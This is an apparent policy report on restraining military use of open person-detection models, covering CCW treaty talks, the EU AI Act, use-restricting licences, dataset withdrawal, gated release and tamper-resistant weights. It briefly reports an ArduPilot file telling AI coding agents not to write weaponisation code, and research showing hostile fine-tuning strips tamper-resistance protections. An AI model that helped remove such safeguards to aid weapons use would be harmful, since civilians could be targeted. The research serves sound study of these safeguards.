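States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

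In 2023 the states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) told a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible instrument, without settling whether it would be binding. The group's Dutch chair worked these elements into a "rolling text". By September 2026 more than 70 states accepted the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, up from 42 a year earlier, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That month nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

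The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, then added pressure on 29 October, voting 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call for negotiations. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea. The United States had voted for the Assembly's resolutions on these weapons in 2023 and 2024. The committee's texts still go to the full Assembly for a final vote, and such resolutions are not binding.

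The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Early in the week, most states backed a Peruvian ambassador's proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the wording changed on the last night. Under the draft at about two on Saturday morning, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected, and by half past three both that phrase and the word "negotiate" were gone. States agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

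The expert group has a mandate for 2027 and 2028, and Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only after the drafting whether the result will be binding. Switzerland, which presided, called this a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. AP's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result mainly to Russia. Jurist and Løvold also blame the United States, because it wanted voluntary norms. The pessimists have the better case, because the veto that removed "negotiate" in November will still exist in 2028.

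Even a binding protocol would apply only to the states that accept it. States that want a treaty could write one outside the CCW, as they did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither. Five European states near Russia have since decided to leave the landmine treaty, which shows that states may abandon such commitments when a neighbour invades another country.

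Since 2021 the ICRC has proposed a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the others by type of target, area, duration and the presence of civilians. The ban would leave all person detectors legal but forbid using them for autonomous targeting of people, which no export rule does. The Zaporizhzhia Molniya, however, was apparently looking for fuel tanks, so the ban would not have covered it. Only the limits on targets and on the presence of civilians would have applied.

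### The EU AI Act

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used, with or without modification, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act can therefore cover a detector used in a shop but not the same detector used in a military drone. Legislators excluded these systems because national security remains a matter for member states and because they considered international humanitarian law better suited to weapons. A military system comes under the Act if a police force later adopts it.

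The Act could affect re-identification models in civilian policing. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using biometrics to identify people remotely in real time in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent imminent threats to life or terrorist attacks, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. Each use generally needs prior approval from a court or independent authority. Searching stored footage this way is allowed but counts as high-risk. To run a targeted search for a suspect, police would need authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making a first identification from facts directly linked to the offence. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest.

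Whether re-identification counts as biometric identification is open to argument. The Act defines biometric identification as recognising human features to establish a person's identity by comparison with a database. Re-identification also searches a gallery, but it attaches no name and works largely from clothing, which is not a feature of the body. A transport company that follows anonymous passengers between platforms is probably outside the definition. Detectives who search a city's cameras using a picture of a named suspect are plainly trying to find a known individual, and a court would probably give that purpose more weight than the system's reliance on clothing.

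The Act mostly exempts free open-source systems unless somebody sells or deploys them for a prohibited or high-risk use. Researchers who post a re-identification model have few duties, and the main obligations fall on the vendor that builds a police product from it and the police force that uses it. These organisations can be identified and have addresses or customers in Europe, so this rule is more likely to work than most of the others.

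### Armed groups and open violators

An armed group cannot join the CCW or file a weapon review. The basic law of war still binds it, including the ban on attacking civilians, and the CCW's protocols can extend to civil wars in states that have accepted that extension. But Islamic State and similar groups attack civilians on purpose. For them, and for a lone attacker, the rules that matter are ordinary criminal laws on explosives and murder, which apply whether or not a drone can recognise people.

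States that openly break the rules are a different problem, because they have already signed many of those rules. Russia, for example, is a party to the protocol that requires weapon reviews. The International Criminal Court can prosecute war crimes on Ukrainian territory, but prosecutors would have to prove what a commander intended. Intent is harder to prove when nobody had targeted the people who died, as in Zaporizhzhia.

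Treaties can still affect such states through the companies that supply them. A distributor can defend selling a robot computer by saying it is a civilian product, but would be less comfortable doing so if most countries had outlawed the weapon it ended up in. Banks and insurers would also ask more questions. This pressure would work slowly, and only on suppliers that care about access to those countries, so it probably wouldn't affect the traders who moved a module made in March 2025 to a Russian missile factory.

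## Licences that forbid military use

Unlike the government rules discussed so far, a licence comes from the model's developer. A developer can quickly write a one-sentence ban on use in weapons and publish it with the weights, but getting users to obey it is harder.

### What a licence can do

Copyright lets an owner control who copies, adapts and distributes a work. A licence is the owner's permission to do those things, usually on conditions. Someone who breaks a condition loses the permission and becomes liable for infringement. No regulator enforces these conditions, so the owner has to find the breach and sue.

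Copyright is poorly suited to enforcing these bans on models. It is unsettled whether copyright protects weights, since a training program, not a person, sets the numbers. Copyright also does not cover use as such. In 2010 the Ninth Circuit, in a case about a program that played World of Warcraft for its user, held that breaking a licence term is infringement only if the conduct involves one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights, such as copying, and flying a drone is not one of those rights. An owner enforcing a ban on weapons may therefore have to sue for breach of contract, and a contract binds only people who agreed to it.

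### Licences that ignore purpose

Permissive licences, such as MIT and Apache 2.0, allow almost any use as long as copies keep the copyright notice. A draft list by a programmer who posts as gboeer classes Megvii's YOLOX and the first three versions of YOLO as permissively licensed or in the public domain. A missile manufacturer could build on any of them without breaking those terms.

Ultralytics publishes its YOLO models under AGPL-3.0, a copyleft licence. Anyone who passes the software on must also pass on the source code, including their own changes, under the same licence. Anyone who lets outsiders use a modified version over a network must offer them the source too.

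The Free Software Foundation's *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007) does not restrict what the software is used for. Section 2 affirms "unlimited permission to run the unmodified Program" and lets people make and run modified versions without conditions if they don't pass those versions to anyone else. Under section 9, nobody has to accept the licence to receive or run a copy.

A ministry that fine-tunes YOLO26 and loads it onto its own drones does not have to give anyone its source code. A company that sells such drones to the ministry has to provide the source to the ministry, but does not have to publish it. One way to comply is a written offer to supply the source to "anyone who possesses the object code", which, read literally, would include an enemy soldier who picked up the drone.

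Ultralytics reads the AGPL more broadly than Albumentations, which sells another vision library on the same two-licence model. In *YOLOv11 AGPL License for On-Premises Use*, Daniel asked on Ultralytics' forum whether he could avoid the paid licence by giving the source code to a single client. The reply was that he would have to publish the entire solution, including the trained weights. Albumentations tells companies that they don't need to buy a licence for internal training alone, and the text of the AGPL supports that reading.

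Ultralytics has a commercial interest in the broader reading of AGPL-3.0, because it sells an enterprise licence to customers who want to keep their code private. Roboflow's *Why AGPL-3.0 Is a Risk for Computer Vision Teams* calls that paid licence "the tell", though Roboflow resells such licences and so has its own reasons to alarm people.

### The Ultralytics policy

Ultralytics sets limits on use in a separate Responsible Use Policy, which does not mention weapons. It requires review and approval before it signs a contract for uses including military and defence applications, police tracking of individuals, and large-scale surveillance. It bans surveillance "used for repression or unlawful targeting", non-consensual surveillance, and anything illegal. A manufacturer that wants a detector for a lawful weapon therefore needs approval, which Ultralytics may grant.

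When it sells a licence, Ultralytics records the intended use and screens the buyer and the country. It does not sell to Russia, Belarus or Iran, among others. It also excludes the whole of Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia region, so its rules also bar sales to firms in the Ukrainian-held city where the Molniya killed three people.

Ultralytics claims that the policy also binds people who only download the open version, "through the Terms and the AGPL-3.0 licence", and that it can terminate their licence for violations. That claim looks weak. Where the documents conflict, Ultralytics' *Terms of Service & User Agreement* takes precedence over the policy, and the model licence takes precedence over the terms. The terms also state that they are not intended to restrict rights under the AGPL. The AGPL ends a person's rights for copying or modifying the software in breach of the AGPL itself, and running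 the software for a purpose the policy forbids does not breach the AGPL.

The company's best argument is a clause in the terms that says two documents don't conflict just because one is silent on a subject. The AGPL doesn't mention surveillance, so both documents might apply. But the AGPL grants unlimited permission to run the program, which covers surveillance too. Many people also install the package from a public repository without seeing the terms, and American courts generally won't enforce website terms against users who had no reasonable notice of them. Someone who opens an account on the company's cloud platform, however, has probably agreed to the policy.

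An owner could instead add a weapons ban to the licence file. Kühn (2026), in *AGPLv3§7¶4 Empowers Users to Thwart Badgeware*, explains why the AGPL's drafters tried to prevent such additions. Under an older licence, a company could offer software as copyleft but add a line forbidding commercial use, leaving users with contradictory terms. The AGPL lets the recipient remove the added line.

Courts have hardly tested the right to remove restrictions added to the AGPL. Neo4j, a database company, licensed its software under the AGPL with an added ban on selling it. When a rival removed the ban, a federal trial court sided with Neo4j. The case ended in a voluntary dismissal before any appeals court ruled. Kühn, who helped write the AGPL and was an expert witness for the losing side, calls the decision "highly problematic". If other courts followed it, a weapons ban added to the AGPL might hold.

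The policy does not cover every paying customer either. A signed contract between Ultralytics and the software company Neural Magic allows use "for any purpose", has no military clause, and gives permanent rights to every version released during its term (Ultralytics, 2023). Roboflow, an authorised reseller, includes a commercial licence even in its free plan for customers who deploy through its platform, so it would have to do any screening of those users.

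Ultralytics does not appear to have commented publicly on the CSIS report that Russia's V2U drone runs YOLOv5. Even if the report is right, the use may not have broken any licence. A Russian manufacturer that gave the army its source code would comply with the AGPL, and with the nearly identical GPL-3.0 that covered YOLOv5 until 2023.

### Licences that restrict use

The Responsible AI Licenses, or RAIL, are licences that restrict use, which researchers and lawyers began writing in the late 2010s. The best known is the CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, released with the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. It forbids uses such as exploiting minors, giving medical advice and producing information for law enforcement, and anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. It does not generally ban military use, so a developer who chooses it to keep a detector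 out of weapons has to add that ban.

Meta's SAM 3 finds, outlines and tracks every object that matches a short written phrase, so a user can detect and track people by typing "person". The *SAM License* (2025) forbids using the model for activities subject to the ITAR, the American rules on military exports, or for "end uses prohibited by Trade Controls, including those related to military or warfare purposes". Meta's *DINOv3 License*, which covers a general image model, has the same clause.

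The SAM 3 licence may not ban all military use. Grammatically, it lists "military or warfare purposes" as examples of ITAR activities and prohibited end uses, not as a separate ban. On that reading, a European army that used SAM 3 to analyse its own drone footage, without American military equipment or data, might not breach the licence. Meta has used broader wording elsewhere: its *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, for a language model, lists "Military, warfare" as a separate prohibited use. Æmotion Studio, which redistributes the SAM 3 weights, summarises their licence as "No military/warfare", which is probably how most people read it.

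Meta's licence is more likely than the Ultralytics policy to bind someone who only downloads the model. It takes effect when someone uses the model, anyone who redistributes the model must include the licence, and a user whose licence Meta terminates must delete the model. Disputes go to the courts of California.

### The dispute over open source

Neither Meta's licence nor any RAIL licence is open source under the Open Source Initiative's definition, which forbids a licence to discriminate against persons or groups, or against a "field of endeavor" such as business or genetic research. The initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* justifies the rule on persons on the grounds that open source benefits from the widest possible range of contributors. The definition also allows a licence to remind users of export law but not to make obeying it a condition.

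The rule also came from experience. The University of California, Berkeley, once released an electronic design program under a licence that barred the South African police from using it. After apartheid ended, the restriction remained in the licence and in versions that other people had built on the program.

Berkus and Smith, a board member of the initiative and a lawyer, defend the rule as essential to free and open-source software in their 2024 talk *Why FOSS Must Be Discrimination Free*. The practical case for it is strong, because large programs combine hundreds of components, and if each author banned a different list of uses, nobody could check them all. Some licences already conflict. A developer who merged AGPL code with SAM 3 into a single program could not lawfully distribute it, because the AGPL requires the whole work to carry its terms and the SAM licence adds restrictions that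 the AGPL forbids.

Critics answer that refusing to judge uses is itself a choice, and that authors should be able to withhold their work from people who will harm others with it. The Hippocratic License, which the developer Coraline Ada Ehmke wrote in 2019, forbids uses that violate human rights. Mitchell (2021), in *Open Source is Discrimination*, argues that the Open Source Definition descends from principles that mostly one person drafted in private, and that opponents of strong copyleft use its vague language on "discrimination" to justify avoiding licences they dislike. His complaint is about share-alike rules, so it weakens the definition's claim to neutrality but doesn't show that a licence ban on weapons use would work.

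Supporters of a ban on military use are right that authors may choose who gets their work, but for person detectors the opponents have the better practical argument. Almost all users are civilians, and they bear most of the legal uncertainty a ban creates.

### ArduPilot and the raid on Russian airfields

ArduPilot, a free autopilot for drones and other vehicles, is the closest parallel to an open detector, because its developers have tried to keep a general-purpose component out of weapons without changing its licence. ArduPilot's *License (GPLv3)* places no limit on use. Instead, the project has a code of conduct in which developers pledge not to "knowingly support or facilitate the weaponization of systems using ArduPilot" (ArduPilot, 2018). The code of conduct forbids them to modify the software for weapons or to design, test or use armed systems that run it, even when they are not representing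 the project. Maintainers can reject code and ban contributors, but they have no authority over people who don't contribute.

In the forum thread *To what extent is this ecosystem used in military cases*, an ArduPilot developer confirmed that the team had voted for this position and conceded that armed forces use the software in many conflicts anyway. "We cannot do much other than not supporting them," he wrote, noting that the line between search-and-rescue equipment and a weapon can be thin. When another user asked about electronic warfare in Ukraine in *Does anyone know how well ArduPilot stands up against EW*, a reply on behalf of the project declined to discuss military matters, and the user doubted that the Russians would have moral qualms.

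In Operation Spider's Web on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small drones. Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) describes ArduPilot as the software that navigated the drones. It also cites reports that the planners trained AI on old Russian aircraft in museums so the drones would strike weak spots. President Zelensky reportedly suggested that the drones hit up to 40 bombers, while an American estimate was about 20 hit and 10 destroyed.

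ArduPilot's creators were astonished. Chris Anderson wrote, "That's ArduPilot, launched from my basement 18 years ago. Crazy" (404 Media, *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software*). His co-creator Jason Short wrote that he would never have predicted it. He added, "I just wanted to make flying robots" (Hamill, 2025, *Battlefield vibe coding and the open source future of drone warfare*). Neither man condemned the attack or appealed to the code of conduct in these comments.

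Hamill also interviewed Amanda Brock, who heads OpenUK, an open-source industry body. She said that Ukraine and Russia could both use ArduPilot, that "laws trump licensing", and that restricting open source because of the raid would be like banning knives after a stabbing. Her comparison is fair for an autopilot but weaker for a model trained specifically to recognise soldiers, which has far fewer peaceful uses.

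ArduPilot has since extended its position to AI coding agents, instructing them in a file never to generate code that supports weaponisation. An agent that reads the file might refuse, but any user can delete the file from their own copy of the project.

### Whom a clause can reach

Consider the same ban on weapons applied to three users.

A licence is easiest to enforce against a company listed on a stock exchange, because it has assets, lawyers and auditors, and a buyer or investor may ask which licences its products depend on. The AGPL also indirectly gives Ultralytics a chance to ask what its software is for, because a defence contractor that wants to keep its code secret will often buy a commercial licence instead. The contractor can avoid the question by switching to YOLOX, training its own model, or giving its military customer the source code, which complies with the AGPL. CodeUA's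 *AeroIntel AI* (2025) describes a system that the software company WEZOM built on YOLOv8 for a government defence agency, to find aircraft, refineries, ports and military vehicles in satellite and drone images. WEZOM could have done this lawfully under either the paid licence or the AGPL.

Owners also have to learn of a breach. *Suspicious violation of Ultralytics commercial mark and AGPL-3.0 license by iscyy/ultralyticsPro repository*, a post by a user called alephpi on the company's forum, reported a public project that advertised paid models based on YOLO. The reply thanked the user and said that Ultralytics doesn't pre-approve or endorse such projects. A breach would be harder to spot inside a weapon, where the software isn't in public view.

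Licensors mostly can't enforce these terms against a ministry at war. Under American law, a copyright owner can claim only money, not an injunction, when the federal government infringes or a contractor infringes with its consent. Courts generally decline to hear claims over another state's military operations. Russia's defence ministry is unlikely to appear before a California judge, or before an arbitrator in San Francisco, as the Ultralytics terms require.

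An armed group has no registered address and already accepts far greater risks than a copyright claim. No licence would have discouraged the weapons cell in northern Yemen from putting an adapted open-source autopilot in its rocket. At most, a clause forbidding military use might give a hosting site or reseller grounds to drop such a group as a customer.

### Evidence that clauses change anything

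If a licence clause does stop a military use, the public would rarely hear about it, because a company that drops a model on its lawyer's advice has no reason to announce it. The publicly known cases mostly show the limits of these clauses. In 2024, researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army described a military chatbot built on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the weights back.

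There is some evidence that bans restrain law-abiding users. In November 2024 Meta exempted American defence agencies and their contractors from Llama's ban on military use. The exemption would have been pointless if they had been ignoring the ban, so the ban had probably kept at least some of them from using Llama. The exemption also showed that the owner can lift the ban whenever it chooses.

Hardware sellers can enforce the same kind of rule more effectively. The *Code of Conduct* of Holybro, a maker of drone electronics, rules out sales for weapons, including systems that identify or locate targets. Unlike a developer who has published model weights, Holybro can refuse an order, although a buyer can still lie or go through a reseller.

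Licence clauses also show contributors, employees and customers what a developer considers acceptable. ArduPilot's code of conduct gives volunteers a reason to turn down a weapons company, and military users get less free expert help because of the project's position. That help matters less now that coding agents can answer many of the same questions.

These licences also restrict lawful users, while their intended targets ignore them. A ban on all military use would apply to army engineers who clear mines with a detector like VFRAME's. The Ultralytics terms forbid tracking anyone without their "knowledge and consent" unless the law expressly permits it. Read literally, they would require a rescue team to have an explicit legal basis for following a lost walker on drone video. Meta screens requests for SAM 3. It turned down dxgddd, an independent developer, who had to appeal and promise that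 his video-game project involved no weapons or surveillance.

Narrower wording would remove some of this burden. A clause could forbid using a model to select people as targets without a human choosing each one, which would still allow mine clearance, rescue and medical evacuation. It would still depend on users obeying it, but a company's lawyers could apply it without guessing what "military" means.

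## Choices open to developers, hosting sites and conferences

A licence applies to people who already have the model. Developers can also act earlier, by not building a model, withholding it or limiting what it can do. Hosting sites can refuse to carry it, and researchers can discourage one another from working on it. None of these steps requires a new law, but most of them require many people to do the same thing, because everyone can get the model from a single website that hosts it.

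### Stopping work

Joseph Redmon created YOLO as a graduate student and released three versions by 2018. In his report on the third, YOLOv3, he asked what people would do with good detectors and acknowledged that the US Office of Naval Research helped fund him. On 20 February 2020 he announced on Twitter that he had stopped doing vision research because "the military applications and privacy concerns eventually became impossible to ignore" (The Decoder's *Well-known AI researcher quits*).

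Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) describes the argument about ethics statements that led to Redmon's announcement that he had left the field. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had just told authors to discuss the wider effects of their work. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, asked for an example of a paper that someone should withhold for that reason, and Redmon offered his own experience. Grosse thought specialists should be the ones to predict social effects, which Redmon called "a really bad argument". Kevin Zakka, a Stanford student, suggested that Redmon could have done more good by staying and using his reputation to raise awareness.

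Redmon's work stayed online after he left, and others continued developing YOLO. Alexey Bochkovskiy, Chien-Yao Wang and Hong-Yuan Mark Liao, whom El Bruno (2020) names as the new developers, published YOLOv4 two months later. Ultralytics released YOLOv5 in June 2020. Clark (2020), covering the newest version in *Import AI 201*, thought that who had built it and why was bigger news than the software. The V2U drone reportedly runs YOLOv5. Megvii, a Chinese company on the US Entity List, built YOLOX from Redmon's YOLOv3.

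By quitting, Redmon probably delayed better detectors by a few months at most, because several groups were already working on the problem and his code was free to copy. He also made a broader claim, about facial recognition, that harmful technologies would not appear if enough researchers thought about the risks, but one researcher quitting doesn't test that. A researcher can also have good personal reasons to stop contributing to something, even if others will continue it.

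### Withdrawing a dataset

The withdrawal of DukeMTMC is the best-studied attempt to take back something vision researchers had published. The dataset consists of surveillance videos from Duke University in North Carolina, and other researchers made it one of the main benchmarks for re-identification. Harvey's *Duke MTMC Dataset* (2021) reports that eight cameras recorded more than 14 hours of video, probably on 14 March 2014, showing about 2,000 people walking between lectures. Harvey also runs VFRAME, the project that detects cluster munitions.

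Harvey examined more than 100 papers that used the videos. In 2018 alone, over 90 research projects in China acknowledged using them, and the users included China's National University of Defense Technology and the army's engineering university. The US Department of Homeland Security also supported or carried out work with the data, and the US Army Research Laboratory had helped fund the dataset.

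The dataset's creators took it down after Harvey's report and an investigation by the Financial Times. Accounts of when this happened range from April to June 2019. The university found that the creators had broken the terms set by its institutional review board, which vets research on people, by filming outdoors and releasing the videos without protections.

#### What the takedown changed

Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how much DukeMTMC was still used after its 2019 takedown. They listed the datasets that other people had made from it, gathered 1,393 papers that cited the original or one of these derivatives, and read 275 of them. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used the data 73 times, which scales up to roughly 370 uses across all 1,393 papers. The true figure is probably higher, because the team kept finding derivatives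 that were missing from its list.

Derived datasets account for most of the continued use of DukeMTMC after its takedown. Peng and colleagues found no remaining source for the original videos, but two derived datasets with the original images were still available. One of them, DukeMTMC-reID, contains the cropped pictures of people that re-identification models need. In *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, the same team had earlier counted at least 135 papers that used the data after the takedown, 116 of them through derivatives.

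Nobody seems to have repeated the full count since, but researchers still use the data. Balasubramanian tested models on DukeMTMC-reID in January 2026. *AIDA-ReID* (2026) used it in May and described the use as "strictly for academic research". *A Generative AI Integrated Multimodal Framework for Low-Latency Multi-Camera Person Re-Identification* (2026) used it in September, and *Intra-Class Diversity Loss for Person Re-Identification* (2026) used it in November, more than seven years after the takedown.

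Part of the reason is how the creators withdrew it. Luccioni, Corry and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets*, point out that the dataset simply vanished from its website. A lead creator apologised in the student newspaper, but nobody told researchers to stop using their copies. The makers of Tiny Images, a collection of small photographs with offensive labels, handled their withdrawal better in 2020 by explaining their reasons on the dataset's page and asking people to delete their copies.

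Benchmarks are also hard to give up. To show that a new model beats last year's, an author has to test it on the same pictures. Each paper that reports a score on DukeMTMC-reID gives the next author a reason to do the same. *A review of Recent Techniques for Person Re-Identification* notes that Duke retracted the data, but the review still uses it for comparison because so many of the papers it covers do.

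Withdrawal had some influence on researchers' behaviour. For *Instruct-ReID* (2023), researchers checked that none of its sources had been withdrawn. *Occlusion-Guided Feature Purification Learning via Reinforced Knowledge Distillation for Occluded Person Re-Identification* (2025) reports results on three Duke-derived benchmarks, but its researchers promised not to release the trained weights or the data-processing code.

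The evidence on MS-Celeb-1M, a face dataset that Microsoft took down in 2019, is more hopeful. Peng and colleagues found 21 GitHub projects offering models trained on it. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four projects using the dataset in December 2022. The two searches may have worked differently, so the actual drop in use could be smaller.

Luccioni and colleagues propose a standard procedure for withdrawing a dataset. Creators would publish a report with their reasons, a timeline and a way to appeal. Each dataset would have a permanent identifier, a central directory would record its status, and conferences would check submissions against the directory. This would mainly help against careless reuse, which is probably the most common kind. A military institute that already has the pictures could ignore the procedure.

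### Staged and gated release

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Irene Solaiman, 2023) describes six degrees of openness: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. A developer can start near the closed end and open the model further as evidence comes in. OpenAI did this with its language model GPT-2 in 2019. It published the smallest version in February and larger ones in May and August, then released the full model in November after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

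Offering a detector only through a hosted service or programming interface rules out many ordinary uses, since a car or a rescue drone can't depend on a connection. The remaining options are to stage the release or control who downloads the model.

Staged release gives the developer time to watch for misuse, which suited GPT-2 because fake articles and spam tend to appear in public. People who misuse a detector do so offline, and investigators might learn of it from wreckage a year later, or never. Six months without reported misuse after a limited release would therefore give the developer very little evidence about whether the model was being misused.

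#### Checking who downloads

Under gated access, people give a name and a purpose and wait for approval before they can download a model. Meta shared its first LLaMA language model this way in February 2023, mainly with researchers, and within about a week someone had posted a copy on the forum 4chan. Meta's gate for SAM 3 is weaker because its licence lets approved users pass the weights on, and at least one other site already offers them.

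The number of users also makes applicants hard to review. If only one in a hundred of the roughly 170,000 daily downloads of the Ultralytics package came from a new applicant, there would be 1,700 applications a day. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take about 35 people working full time, and ten minutes is not long enough to tell a Turkish robotics company from a front company. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) treats customer checks mainly as a tool for hosted models, whose developers can keep monitoring customers after approving them.

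Gating suits datasets better than models, especially datasets with pictures of identifiable people. The DukeMTMC creators collected no information about users, so they had no list of people to contact when they withdrew the data. Users who want the *Instruct-ReID* annotations must accept an agreement and also get approval from the owners of the underlying pictures. Gating is also more manageable for a benchmark, which has hundreds or thousands of users instead of millions.

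#### Tiers

The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, proposes tiered release in its report *Beyond the binary*. Developers would open a model only as far as they can show that doing so is safe. Governments' AI safety institutes would test models against specific threats, and the most capable models would face the strictest conditions. The report is about advanced general-purpose models. The think tank also warns against judging all open models together, noting that some of the ten most downloaded text generators on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, are about 400 times the size of others.

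A release scheme that ranked models by general capability would put every person detector in the most open tier. One that assessed weapons use specifically would probably put most new detectors there too, because older ones already do nearly the same job. The exception would be a model with an ability that existing detectors lack.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises developers to assess the range of versions that other people might make from a model, because users will modify it. Before releasing a detector, a developer could adapt it and an older public model to the same task and compare them. If the new one does little better, holding it back would protect almost nobody. If it does much better, the developer could offer it first to rescue services and academic groups under an agreement, although vetting users this way can bring a model under export rules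 that a public release avoids.

CFG points out that one company can freely publish a model that another has judged too dangerous to release openly. That applies even more to detectors, because a university group can train a good one. A tier system would need the main developers in China, the United States and Europe to agree on what counts as a new ability.

### Weights that resist retraining

A technical fix would be to publish a model that works normally but nobody can usefully fine-tune for certain tasks. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024) tried to build such a model in *SOPHON*.

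SOPHON alters an already trained model in two alternating loops. In the first, it plays the part of a misuser by fine-tuning a copy of the model on the forbidden task and measuring how well the copy does. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same fine-tuning would have worked worse. In the second loop, it trains the model on its permitted task again, to repair the damage. Written as a quantity to make as small as possible, the goal is

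−(error on the forbidden task after simulated fine-tuning) + μ × (error on the permitted task).

The minus sign means that a larger error on the forbidden task is better, and μ sets the weight of the permitted task. The researchers tested the method on seven forbidden tasks and six network designs, and fine-tuning the protected models took about as many resources as training from scratch, or more.

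Those tests covered models that classify or generate images, not detectors. Hong, Xiang and Liu (2025), in *Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning*, later tested five such protection methods, including SOPHON, against 15 kinds of attempt to undo the protection and found their robustness unsatisfactory. The tests in the SOPHON paper covered only retraining on the forbidden task. Hong and colleagues also describe an indirect route, in which retraining on less than 10% of the data from the permitted task destroyed the protection of two earlier methods. The inventors of those methods had reported that they withstood attackers who had 30% of it.

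Research on general models has had similar problems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the best methods for making a model forget a dangerous skill survive only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the real-world value of tamper-resistant models as a gap in the evidence. It also notes that OpenAI used some tamper-resistance techniques in its open gpt-oss models and reported that hostile fine-tuning did not push them past the company's danger thresholds.

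#### Why small models gain least

Deng and colleagues acknowledge that even if SOPHON worked perfectly, someone who couldn't fine-tune the protected model could train a new one. The protection can therefore add at most the work of training a model from scratch.

Training a large language model with 10^26 operations would take about 30,000 years on a single chip that sustains 10^14 operations a second. By the estimate in the section on export controls, a large person detector needs about 4 × 10^19 operations, which the same chip completes in under five days. The best possible lock on a detector would force a determined user to train one from scratch, a delay of less than a week of computing plus the time to collect public photographs. In practice, they could avoid this delay by starting from an older model without a lock.

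The permitted and forbidden tasks are also too similar. SOPHON can plausibly separate recognising animals from recognising something unrelated, but finding lost hikers from a drone requires the same ability as finding soldiers from one, so a developer could not block the second task and keep the first.

### Leaving out people or aerial views

A developer could instead leave some material out of the training data. For some general models, this works better than tamper-resistant unlearning. The *Singapore Consensus* describes an experiment in which removing text about biological hazards before training made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning that material as post-training methods did.

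Casper and colleagues report that filtering seems to give durable protection when it removes an entire scientific field, but not when it removes something simpler or narrower. The removed material also has to be hard to replace, as specialist biology is. Pictures of people are easy to find. More than half of the training photographs in COCO contain at least one person, and a user could add the "person" class back by retraining on them. With 10,000 pictures, this would take less than two hours on one data-centre chip, by the arithmetic used earlier for tomatoes.

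Leaving out the person class would hurt road-safety research most. Large car makers train their own detectors and would manage without the public ones. Universities, cities that count pedestrians at crossings, and small firms that make forklift warning systems would lose a free tool and each have to rebuild it. A detector that finds cars and dogs but ignores people would also be dangerous if somebody installed it without reading the documentation.

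If developers left aerial pictures out of their training data, road users would not be affected. The change would mainly harm rescue teams, whose drones need that view. Public sets of aerial pictures already exist, so the omission would delay a capable builder by little more than the time it takes to find one.

Neither omission would have affected most of the weapons described earlier, because few are known to use a person detector. Detectors that accept written instructions would be hard to restrict this way, since they learn from captioned pictures and a huge number of captions mention people.

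### Hosting sites

Most people find vision models and datasets on a few websites. GitHub hosts code, Hugging Face hosts models and datasets, and Roboflow runs a public library of datasets and detectors that its users have made, including collections of images of tanks and military aircraft. These companies can remove a file without a court order or a new law.

GitHub has already had to decide how to treat dual-use files. In March 2021 it took down working attack code for a flaw in Microsoft's email server that criminals were then exploiting. Security researchers objected, and in June GitHub rewrote its policy to allow dual-use security tools and to act against material that directly supports an ongoing attack. The rule is reasonable for attack code, because the attacks are visible on the internet. It would almost never lead to action against a detector, because the host would have to learn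 that a particular file was guiding a particular drone. GitHub has also long warned users that its public site is not designed for ITAR-controlled military data, and has left compliance to them.

A model's owner on Hugging Face can require users to share their contact details, or can approve each user by hand. In June 2022, Hugging Face itself restricted and then blocked downloads of a language model that a YouTuber had trained on hateful posts from 4chan, though copies survived elsewhere. In May 2025, Civitai, a site for image generators, banned models that imitate real people after payment companies threatened to stop serving it.

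In both cases the harm was visible in the product, but it isn't visible in a published detector of people or vehicles, so a moderator has only the description to go on. Datasets offer slightly more evidence, because their labels show what someone wanted a model to detect. The Zhousidun labels for radars and missile launchers on destroyers, for example, have no obvious civilian use. But labels on submunitions might come from deminers, and an uploader who expects scrutiny can rename the labels "part A" and "part B".

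A ban on military datasets would work best against hobbyists and students who describe their projects honestly, and these uploaders are already the easiest to deal with.

#### Keeping records

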